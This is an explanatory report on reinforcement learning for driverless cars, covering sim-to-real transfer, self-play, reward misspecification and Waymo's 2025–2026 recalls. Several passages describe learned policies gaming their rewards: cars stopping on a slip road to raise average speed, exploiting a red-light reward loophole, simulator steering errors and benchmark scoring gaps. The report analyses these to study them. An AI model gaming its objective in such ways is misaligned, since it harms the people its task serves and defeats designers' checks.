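Engineers commonly respond with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings at random during training, hoping that real conditions will fall within the range covered. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) multiplied each steering and acceleration command by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1 that the policy could not observe. Policies trained without this variation worked in their original simulator but made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a simulator with more complex vehicle behaviour, because they steered too much or too little.

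The method helps only within the range the engineer chose. The same team varied the friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3. The wet roads in the earlier braking example had coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3, so these policies never trained on surfaces that slippery.

A wider range of training conditions creates another difficulty, which *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) states as a theorem. Suppose a policy cannot tell a dry road from an icy one, and braking late earns 10 more points of reward than braking early on the dry road but 10 fewer on ice. If the policy brakes late with probability p, it loses an average of 10(1 − p) points on the dry road and 10p on ice, compared with the better choice on each. At least one of these losses is always 5 or more, however much the policy trains. To address this, Han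 and Feng let the policy infer the road type from its recent experience and act more cautiously while that inference is uncertain.

The vehicle itself can also change, for instance when it carries a heavy load. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025, *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving*) found in simulation that correcting the control commands did not make up for drastic changes of this kind. A heavily loaded car may need to start braking earlier, which correcting the brake command cannot achieve.

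There is less evidence from real roads. Nuro, which develops delivery robots and robotaxis, trained a policy in simulation to choose among paths proposed by an imitation-trained network, with a separate estimate of risk. In 2024 Booher and colleagues reported that the policy transferred successfully to a real fleet. Canevaro and colleagues still regard transfer as unsolved for planners like their own, which work from lists of detected objects.

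### What a policy learns from copies of itself

Self-play makes up for the shortage of realistic traffic by having many copies of a policy drive among one another. Its best-known success in driving is GIGAFLOW, published by Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues in 2025. Their policy, trained without any human driving data, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which it collided or left the road. This distance was measured in self-play, where the surrounding drivers had learned the same habits.

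Sisask and colleagues tried a similar approach, aiming to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two policies on a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes, placing 32 vehicles at a time in areas 200 metres square. Each vehicle received a different mix of rewards, so some put avoiding collisions above all else and others largely ignored them. One policy, a transformer network with about 640,000 parameters, trained on 57 years' worth of driving in eight to ten days.

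On a standard set of CARLA routes, this policy had a driving score of 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. Part of the gap comes from unfamiliar roads. GIGAFLOW had trained on CARLA's maps, while the Tartu policies sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns, which the team suspects were unlike anything in their training. GIGAFLOW also did better outside those maps. On recorded scenes from Waymo's data, it collided in 0.43 per cent of cases, compared with 2.20 per cent for the Tartu transformer. GIGAFLOW's network was also about ten times larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the map.

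The two simulators also had different rules for red-light violations. The team reviewed 110 violations and estimated that in 84 per cent of them the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. CARLA counted this as a violation if the car had not fully entered the junction, but the training simulator did not. In the other 16 per cent, the policy exploited a loophole in the reward function.

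In 63 test scenarios on the Tartu map, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and one behind a stop or yield line. They never collided, but in 59 per cent of the scenarios the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. Hiding the lines changed the outcome only once. Two copies of a policy can settle priority by a custom like this because each reacts as the other has learned to expect, but a human on the main road would expect the car at the line to wait.

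The policy often did not stop for pedestrians. During training, pedestrians followed fixed paths, and the reward did not cover yielding to them. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped in 39 per cent of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it drove behind them in 71 per cent, stopped in 14 per cent and drove across in front of them in 15 per cent. The policy also received the exact positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, including any that a wall would hide from a real car's sensors. The team considers the policy's collision rates too high for real traffic and plans to add hidden objects and sensor errors to the training.

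### Does reinforcement learning cure distribution shift?

The case for RL is that it trains the policy on states the policy reaches through its own actions. Canevaro and colleagues write that their policy learns "at exactly the states it encounters during deployment", which would be true if the simulator and the road responded identically to every action.

Suppose instead that each decision has probability δ of leading to an outcome on the road that the simulator would not have produced. In the worst case, the policy never recovers, and each remaining decision costs 1. The earlier sum applies with δ in place of ε, so the extra cost can be as high as T²δ. With δ = 0.001 and 300 decisions, this is 90, even for a policy that drives perfectly in the simulator. A policy trained to recover from many kinds of disturbance should do much better than this worst case, which is the main argument for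 randomisation. But it can only be trained on disturbances that the simulator can produce.

Canevaro and colleagues also tested their RL-trained policy on InterPlan, which adds rare and difficult situations to nuPlan. The policy scored 37.1 on the official set of 80 scenes, while PLUTO, an imitation planner it had beaten by eight points in the standard reactive test, scored 49.3. The comparison is not entirely even, because PLUTO receives extra information about lane centre lines. Still, training on states that its own actions led to did not give the policy an advantage over PLUTO in the situations furthest from its training.

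Developers can add real failures to the simulator. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,843 times a robotaxi in Beijing or Guangzhou handed over to its safety driver or the driver intervened. For each case, their program searches for another road user whose movement was absent from the policy's training, such as a cyclist riding fast across a junction, and then rebuilds the scene in simulation. In some training runs that road user repeats the recorded movement, and in others the traffic reacts freely, so that the policy does not just memorise one response.

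Training on safety drivers' interventions makes an unfamiliar situation familiar, but only after a car has met it. The program must also be able to recognise what caused the intervention. If a safety driver took over in front of a flooded lane while every nearby car and pedestrian was behaving normally, the program would find no unusual movement, classify the intervention as casual and leave it out of the training.

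## How does a badly specified reward produce dangerous behaviour?

Specification failures, in which the reward permits or favours harm, usually result from ordinary mistakes. An engineer may set the penalty for a crash too low, or reward behaviour that is good in most situations but bad in a few. Most of the evidence comes from simulators and model cars, so it does not show how often such mistakes have caused crashes on public roads.

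### Why driving has no given reward

A chess program can use the result of the game as its reward because the rules determine who has won, but a car trip has no comparable result. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what a complete score would have to cover: progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. An engineer has to measure each of these and combine them into one number. The people affected would weigh them differently, and the right weights may vary by region. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward function serves these people well.

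Even progress is hard to score, because an obvious measure, the share of the route completed, can miss what passengers care about. A taxi that always stops halfway averages 50 per cent, the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, but most passengers would rather have a cancelled ride than be left halfway.

Much of a trip's value also becomes known only at the end, after thousands of actions, so the learning algorithm must work out which of them mattered. Engineers therefore add intermediate rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. This practice is called reward shaping.

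### Hints that backfire

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on RL for driving and found reward shaping in 13 of them, and arguably in two more. Some of the rewards encouraged cars to steer straight or to overtake other vehicles. Another penalised changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

Penalties of the wrong size can produce dangerous behaviour. Another of the reviewed reward functions, written for motorway driving, deducts 0.25 for a lane change and 10 for a collision. Suppose a car with this reward function drives in a city, and changing lanes would remove a 2 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian at the kerb. Going by these two terms alone, the lane change incurs a penalty of 0.25 and avoids an average penalty of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so the policy gets more reward by staying close to the pedestrian.

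There is a safe way to give hints. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if it takes the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is a number that the engineer assigns to each state, s and s′ are the states before and after an action, and γ is the discount factor. Φ could be higher the closer the car is to its destination. Over a whole trip the intermediate terms cancel. If Φ is zero wherever a trip can end, including in a crash, the hints add up to −Φ(start) whatever route the car takes. They can speed up learning, but they cannot make a bad trip score better than a good one. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the papers with shaping in detail, and none separated the hints from the true reward or discussed a guarantee of this kind.

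Reward shaping remains common. The reward in *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) encourages lane-centring and gentle steering, and it deducts 10 for critical failures, which include both crashing and stopping in the lane. The designers presumably wanted to prevent needless stops, but stopping in the lane can be the correct minimal risk condition for a driverless car. Under this reward, a car that halts in front of a flooded street would lose as much as one that crashes.

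### Eight checks on a reward function

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks on a reward function that an engineer can make without first choosing a learning algorithm. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the function, while failing one of the others is a warning that it may have one.

| Check | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward contains hints with no guarantee that they are harmless | A bonus for overtaking |
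| 2. Order of preference | The reward ranks two trips differently from people | A trip that ends in a crash scores above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving scores above parking at a crash risk that people would refuse | Driving on at a one-in-three risk of a crash |
| 4. Learnable loophole | A bad habit raises the return | Driving in circles to collect a progress reward repeatedly |
| 5. Missing attribute | The reward omits an outcome that matters | Harsh acceleration costs nothing |
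| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair bill both include damage to the car |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Engineers adjust the reward until the policy performs well | Lowering the crash penalty because the car will not move |
| 8. Incomplete description | A publication omits the reward, discount, time step or conditions that end a trip | Only 1 of 10 papers examined closely gave all four |

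All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more recent example. At first, a high reward for speed produced cars that only accelerated and soon crashed, so the researchers reduced it. In a later version, the cars changed lanes endlessly, so the researchers added a constant reward for driving in the rightmost lane. Each change corrected a fault that the researchers had seen, so a fault that appears only in fog would remain if nobody watched the policy drive in fog.

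### The indifference point

The third check can be made exact. Suppose a successful trip has a return of S, a trip that ends in a crash K, and staying parked P. If the probability of a crash is p, driving and parking have the same expected return when

(1 − p)S + pK = P, so p = (S − P) / (S − K)

This value of p is the indifference point, and at any lower crash risk driving has the higher expected return. With rewards of 100 for success, −200 for a crash and 0 for parking, p is 100/300, or one in three. To tolerate only one crash in 100,000 trips, an engineer would need to set the crash reward K to 100 − 100 × 100,000, which is about −10 million.

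Knox and colleagues made this calculation for published reward functions, using the probability of success instead of the probability of a crash. They could estimate returns for nine of the ten papers they studied most closely. In seven of the nine, a car that crashed halfway to its destination scored higher than one that stayed parked, so driving scored higher than staying parked however likely a crash was. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where road-safety standards do not apply.

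The reward published with the CARLA driving simulator in 2017 is one of the seven. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, the same amount it gives for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The remaining two reward functions passed the second check. LeTS-Drive (2019) was for driving through crowds, and the one by David Isele and colleagues (2018) was for crossing junctions with a blocked view.

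| Reward function | Success | Parked | Crash halfway | Crash risk at indifference | Distance per collision at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 1,003 | 0 | 501 | None: crashing beats parking | None |
| LeTS-Drive | −31.42 | −120 | About −2,342 | 3.8% | 1.02 km |
| Junction crossing | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 16.5% | 0.11 km |

(For LeTS-Drive, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The figure of −2,342 includes it and matches the risk that the paper reports.)

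Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even under the LeTS-Drive reward, the strictest of the nine, driving would score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. The estimate depends on assumptions about route length and speed, but only enormous errors in these would change the conclusion.

These were research projects in simulation, and a low crash penalty can help an inexperienced policy keep exploring. Knox and colleagues reply that the low penalty belongs in a temporary shaping reward. The true reward defines the task, so its crash penalty should not depend on how well the current policy drives.

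### Better optimisation, worse driving

A stronger learning algorithm does not correct a faulty reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical overview, formally defines a reward function as hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, meaning the score the designer cares about. It adds that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree.

In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested how the effect of a badly specified reward depends on a policy's capability. They trained policies with deliberately imperfect rewards for traffic control, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game, varying factors such as network size and training length. In one traffic task, the true aim was to shorten journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge onto the motorway, while larger ones learned to stop on the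 slip road and hold back the cars behind, which kept motorway traffic moving fast. Average speed rose and journeys took longer. In the epidemic task, one reward left out the political downsides of restrictions, and in the glucose task the reward measured health risk but not the cost of treatment.

More capable policies often earned a higher stated reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases, behaviour was acceptable up to a certain network size, then abruptly became much worse. Tests of a small policy may therefore miss a fault that appears when the developer trains a larger one with the same reward.

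### Exploiting simulators and driving scores

A policy can also exploit errors in the simulator. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained on a simulated racetrack and transferred to a one-tenth-scale model car. The simulator lets the steering swing from one extreme to the other in a single time step, which no real car can do. A policy that relies on this makes the model car slalom, so the team gives a reward of −2 each time the policy commands such a swing.

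Taken literally, this rule penalises only swings between the two extremes. A swing from 0.99 to −0.99 has a product of about −0.98, so it is not penalised. The reported results include no policy trained without the rule, so its effect is unknown. The better of two policies trained with it avoided a head-on collision in 60 per cent of ten trials at 1 metre per second, compared with 10 per cent for a conventional planner.

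Benchmark scores also have loopholes, which a policy can exploit when developers use the scores as rewards. One Waymo benchmark compares a car's planned path with up to three paths that human raters have scored. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways to exploit it. The benchmark checks the plan only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the path can deviate between those times without losing points. It also counts only the best match among the rated paths, so a policy can learn to match whichever path is easiest in each training scene. For training, the team used a version that checks every second and combines the rated paths using weights that the policy cannot influence.

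Lu and colleagues describe these as avoidable risks and do not report a policy exploiting them. But their comparison shows that a policy's overall score can rise without improving much in new situations. After RL, the average score of a policy called Curious-VLA rose by 1.33 points over all 438 driving sequences but by only 0.15 on the 100 it had not trained on.

Other experiments show what happens when a reward leaves something out. In *HAD* (2026), a policy trained on a distance-based reward scored 3.9 on one comfort measure, while a policy trained on a composite score that included safety and comfort scored 84.5. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) reports an overall score of 72.0 after training on safety terms alone, and 85.3 when the reward also included progress and comfort. The results are strong evidence for the effect of a missing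 attribute, but the tests used much the same measures as the rewards, so they cannot reveal an outcome that both leave out.

### Why not use an enormous crash penalty?

A crash penalty of 10 million, the remedy suggested by the indifference calculation, is hard for a policy to learn from. Suppose a policy crashes once in 100,000 trips and trains in batches of 10,000 trips. About 90 per cent of batches will contain no crash, and the policy will train on them as if crashing carried no penalty. When a crash does occur, its penalty is ten times the total reward for the other trips in the batch. The standard deviation of the return is about 31,600 points per trip, so estimating the average return to within 10 points (one standard error) takes about 10 million trips.

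The problem is reversed at the start of training, when an untrained policy crashes on almost every trip and the quickest way to raise its return is to stop moving. In *DriveMind* (2025), a policy trained with one common RL algorithm and a reward that consisted only of a collision penalty settled at a speed near zero. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) warns that the estimate of future returns can become too pessimistic when an inexperienced policy collects many penalties, and recommends giving the policy enough positive rewards early on.

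Excessive caution can also cause the crash that the penalty was meant to prevent. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) studied a car that must recover from a skid and avoid an obstacle. Raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2 reduced the success rate, perhaps because the policy became too conservative to make the necessary manoeuvre.

Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy, which imitation learning can provide, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. Both methods keep the final objective strict. Sivashangaran and colleagues use no crash penalty. A crash ends the episode, so the car loses the rewards it would have earned afterwards. At 5 points per step at full throttle and a discount factor of 0.99, this loss is at most about 500 points. The scheme avoids timid driving on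 a racetrack, but it fails the second check because a car that drives and then crashes scores higher than a parked car, which earns nothing.

*CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) keeps penalties for collisions but limits how much a rare disaster can change the policy in one update. This makes training more stable, but two crashes beyond the limit may have the same effect on the policy even if one is far more serious.

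A simpler reward may also help. *CaRL* (2025) reports that rewards with many competing terms led to degenerate policies when training used large batches. It instead rewards the car mainly for how much of the route it completes, which allowed training on 300 million samples. This solves an optimisation problem, but designers must still choose how much risk to tolerate.

### Constraints, learned rewards and ranked rules

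Constrained RL separates the crash limit from the reward. The engineer states a tolerable crash rate d, and training maximises

E[G] subject to E[N] ≤ d

where G is the return without a crash penalty and N is the number of crashes per trip. A common method maximises E[G] − λ(E[N] − d), raising λ while the policy crashes too often and lowering it when the crash rate is below the limit. Here λ acts as the crash penalty, but the algorithm finds its value. This is a better way to state the objective, because regulators and the public can debate "one crash in 100,000 trips" more easily than a penalty of 10 million.

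Rare events are still hard to measure. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the crash rate is below one in 100,000 trips would take about 300,000 independent trips, even if none ended in a crash. The limit is also an average over all trips. If one trip in 1,000 takes place in fog, a policy could crash on 1 per cent of its foggy trips and still meet the limit, as long as it never crashed in other conditions. A separate limit for fog would prevent this, but only if the engineer thought to include one. Fixed limits on the car's actions at runtime are a different safeguard, since they apply even when training has failed.

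Selim and colleagues use a reward that works partly like a constraint. They train on 3.2-second segments, and a collision replaces the segment's entire return with −5. Progress made before the crash therefore cannot offset the penalty, although the size of the penalty still determines how much risk is worthwhile.

Another approach is to learn the reward from data. *DriveReward* (2026) uses a model's predicted driving score as the reward. In simulated driving, RL with this reward raised a policy's result from 40.2 to 51.4, compared with 55.0 when the reward came from the explicit scoring rules. A learned reward is most useful where no such rules exist, but engineers then have no simple way to check it. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) removed the crash penalty and relied on a vision-language model's interpretation of the scene. Its policy had the lowest rate of extreme collisions among the methods compared,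 though some others navigated as well or better. This shows that a learned signal can carry information about danger, but not that it sets an acceptable level of risk.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write reward functions for a racing game. Before training, they compared each function with earlier judgements about which of two drives was better. A function that agrees with P of n judgements scores (2P − n)/n, so agreement on 80 of 100 gives 0.6. The method automates Knox and colleagues' second check but cannot replace the third. Reward functions with crash penalties of 200 and 10 million both rank a successful trip above parking and parking above a crash, so both would score 1 on those comparisons.

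Ranked rules avoid exchange rates. In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed "rulebooks", in which a car first compares its options by the most important rule, such as avoiding harm to people, and uses less important rules only to break ties. No amount of comfort can then compensate for a collision. But every movement carries some risk of a collision, so a car that strictly minimised this risk would stay parked. The engineer therefore has to decide which risks are small enough to treat as equal. Like the indifference point, this threshold determines how much collision risk the car accepts for the sake of other goals.

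Knox and colleagues also consider expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If a trip is worth 20 dollars and the only possible harm is one death, the trip is worth taking when the chance of that death is below about one in 580,000. The valuation is open to dispute, but the engineer has to defend a public number instead of a weight found by trial and error.

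Of these approaches, constraints with separate limits for known hazards make the trade-off clearest. All of them still require choosing a tolerable risk and gathering evidence about rare crashes.

### When a rare situation exposes a wrong trade-off

A wrong trade-off in the reward can stay hidden while conditions are easy. Suppose two driving policies both receive 100 for a successful trip and 0 for staying parked, but one is trained with a crash penalty of 200 and the other with a penalty of 10 million. On a dry day with a crash risk of one in a million, driving has an expected return of nearly 100 under the first reward and 90 under the second, so both cars drive. On black ice with a crash risk of 1 per cent, the expected returns are 97 and about −100,000, so the first car still drives and the second stays parked.

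If black ice occurs on one trip in 10,000, the right decision is the same under both rewards on the other 9,999, so ordinary test drives and a good average score would not reveal which penalty the engineer had used. After a crash on ice, the developer might blame distribution shift and add icy roads to the training. The first policy would still drive, because under its reward, driving has the higher expected reward whenever the crash risk is below one in three.

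Errors can also be wrongly blamed on the reward. Offline RL can overestimate the value of actions that are rare in its training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* classes this as reward hacking, but the reward function may be sound, and changing it might not fix the error.

Once investigators have reconstructed the scene, they can tell the two causes apart by simulating it many times with the policy's action and many times with a safer one, then comparing the average returns. If the dangerous action has the higher average return, the reward is badly specified. If it has the lower one, the policy failed to learn that the safer action was better, and the investigators should examine its training data and its perception of the ice.

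## What has happened when driverless cars met conditions they could not handle?

Driverless cars in the United States have driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and along closed freeway lanes. In several cases the car had already detected the hazard, and some failures happened again after the company had changed its software or restricted where its cars could go. The best records are the short recall reports that manufacturers write themselves and submit to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall usually means a software update. Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank in its reports on school buses, floodwater and construction zones, though it gave partial explanations elsewhere in them. It did not state in any of the three which components were learned, or whether RL had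 played any part in training them.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

Drivers in the US must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast footage of a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The car had no safety operator and passed close to students who were getting off, according to NHTSA (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 more cases. In one, a car moved while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

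Waymo explains the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The automated driving system has features that keep it from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features did not cause the problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car could stop correctly for a school bus, determine that it was in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the path.

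The update changed the predictions, and a rule that had worked with the old ones then produced dangerous behaviour. School buses were behaving as they always had, so the new fault did not come from a change on the road. The evidence suggests that it lay in prediction and in the ranking of two rules, but does not show whether a neural network, hand-written code or both applied that ranking.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The updated cars prioritized staying still for a school bus over getting out of its way. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

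Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the update. Austin's school police had cited the company 20 times by early December, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025). Their video shows a car passing a bus on 1 December, two weeks after the update, when the bus's red lights had been on for nearly a minute. Waymo refused the district's request to stop operating, and said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo counted only the 12 citations it attributed to the fault, so some of the other passes may have had different causes.

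On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) bases this account on preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. The November update could have worked as designed and still not prevented this pass, because the error was in the assistant's answer.

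In November 2026 NHTSA (2026) opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a remedy worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. The update may still have made incidents less frequent, because the first known event came only eight weeks before that date and the query opened almost a year after it. If there had been 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 30 in the following 50, for example, the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 0.6. But the update was supposed to stop the cars from passing school buses, and they continued to do so.

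According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, since the period includes parts of two school terms. But a citation requires someone to record a car passing a stopped bus and the police to act on it. Much better evidence would be the proportion of stopped buses that the cars passed, calculated from their own logs.

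### Floodwater the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross but continued at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down for such water on faster roads instead of stopping.

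The evidence suggests that the fault was in planning, since the car had the warning it needed. Waymo does not explain why the fault concerned faster roads. Perhaps the system gave too much weight to the danger of being hit from behind if it stopped in fast traffic, and too little to the water. Or the car may have had too little time at higher speed to judge the water's depth, in which case perception was partly at fault.

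Waymo's first remedy was, in effect, to restrict the cars' ODD. On the day of the event it began using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads with an elevated risk of flooding. This protects passengers even if the car cannot recognise the edge of its domain, because the company can withdraw cars based on a weather forecast. But weather forecasts do not cover blocked drains or burst water mains, which can also flood roads.

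Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed its report on 6 May. That month it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The article does not give the speed limits, so these streets may have been slower roads that the April restrictions did not cover.

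### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Pierre Kreitmann, one of the company's engineering directors, warned that construction and police activity, both of which later caused trouble, can be different on freeways.

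Freeways were now part of the declared domain. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs, which is a failure of perception. The closures were planned, so up-to-date maps could also have kept the cars away. Waymo's recall reports do not specify whether the domain included closed freeway lanes, but excluding them would have helped only if the car recognised the closure or the company knew about it beforehand. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place, including better awareness of closures.

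On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one May incident, told CBS San Francisco that police chased his car as it sped through a construction zone (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

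Waymo attributes the May entries to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. Only the system's internal values could show which occurred, because either error can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a planner scores each option by multiplying the probability of a danger by a weight for its seriousness, then picks the option with the lower score. Staying in lane behind a suspected hazard has a probability of 0.9 and a weight of 4, which gives a score of 3.6. Crossing the cones scores p × C, where p is the estimated probability that the lane is closed and C is the weight on entering a closed lane. With p = 0.3 and C = 10, the score is 3, so the car crosses. Raising either p to 0.9 or C to 30 would bring that score to 9 and keep the car in its lane. The crossing could therefore result from a recognition error, if p was too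 low, or a wrong priority, if C was too low. Waymo's planner may work quite differently, but the same problem arises in any system that weighs one hazard against another.

The June update addressed both possibilities. It made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also allowed remote staff to help more. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and public rides returned first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

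Eight more Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo narrowed its automated driving system's scope of operation to keep cars away from such lanes, but three more drove into a coned-off work area on 9 November. These details of recall 26E086 come from *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong that draws on the trade site Carscoops. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) gives the same dates and counts. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 cases.

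Tiền Phong reports that cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles marked the closures in the first eight cases, and that the cars did not identify them correctly. This suggests another perception failure, but neither outlet gives a fuller technical account.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the department acted on two incidents. Three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which police slow down the traffic behind them. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reported that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow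 it down. Judging by the dates, the three cars of 5 November are separate from the three of 9 November.

The DMV noted that similar events in May had already led to a restriction and corrective action before the November incidents. Its ban lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, but continued them on ordinary streets and kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It filed the second freeway recall on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's whole driverless fleet. The company was still working on a permanent remedy.

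### A police officer hidden from view

Waymo filed another recall the same day, also for the whole fleet. On 8 May 2026 one of its cars reached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand, and stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car drove forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

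Perception had worked when it mattered, since the car recognised the signal and obeyed it. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that the system did not adequately maintain the command while the officer was out of sight. A controller that acts only on its current view has no reason to keep waiting once the officer disappears. It needs a memory, which in its simplest form would be

mₜ = the officer's signal at time t, if the car can see one; otherwise mₜ₋₁

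where mₜ is the command in force. With this rule, "stop" remains in force until the car sees a new signal. But if the officer has left, the car will wait forever, so the designer must also decide when a command expires or when the car should ask for help. The press accounts of the filing do not describe the rule Waymo chose.

Waymo completed this update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company identified no other collision from the same fault. It is too early to judge whether the update works, especially as officers seldom direct traffic by hand at junctions and even more rarely disappear from view while doing so.

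### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. NHTSA (2026) said that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The NTSB's preliminary findings, which draw on video, differ slightly. They describe five vehicles queuing at a stop-controlled junction. The child got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, into the path of the Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 miles per hour. The car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

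Waymo said the car braked hard as soon as the child emerged and slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so at 6 miles per hour the car would have had about an eighth of its original energy. Waymo also cited a model in which an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

The comparison concerns how fast the car reacted, which leaves the question of whether it should have been going more slowly. Suppose it had braked equally hard with the child the same distance ahead. The highest speed v from which it could have stopped in time satisfies

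v² = 17² − 6² = 253

so v is about 16 miles per hour. On this simple reckoning, a car approaching at 15 would have stopped short of her. The calculation ignores the fact that a slower car would have reached the spot at a different moment, but it shows how much can depend on a small difference in approach speed. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time.

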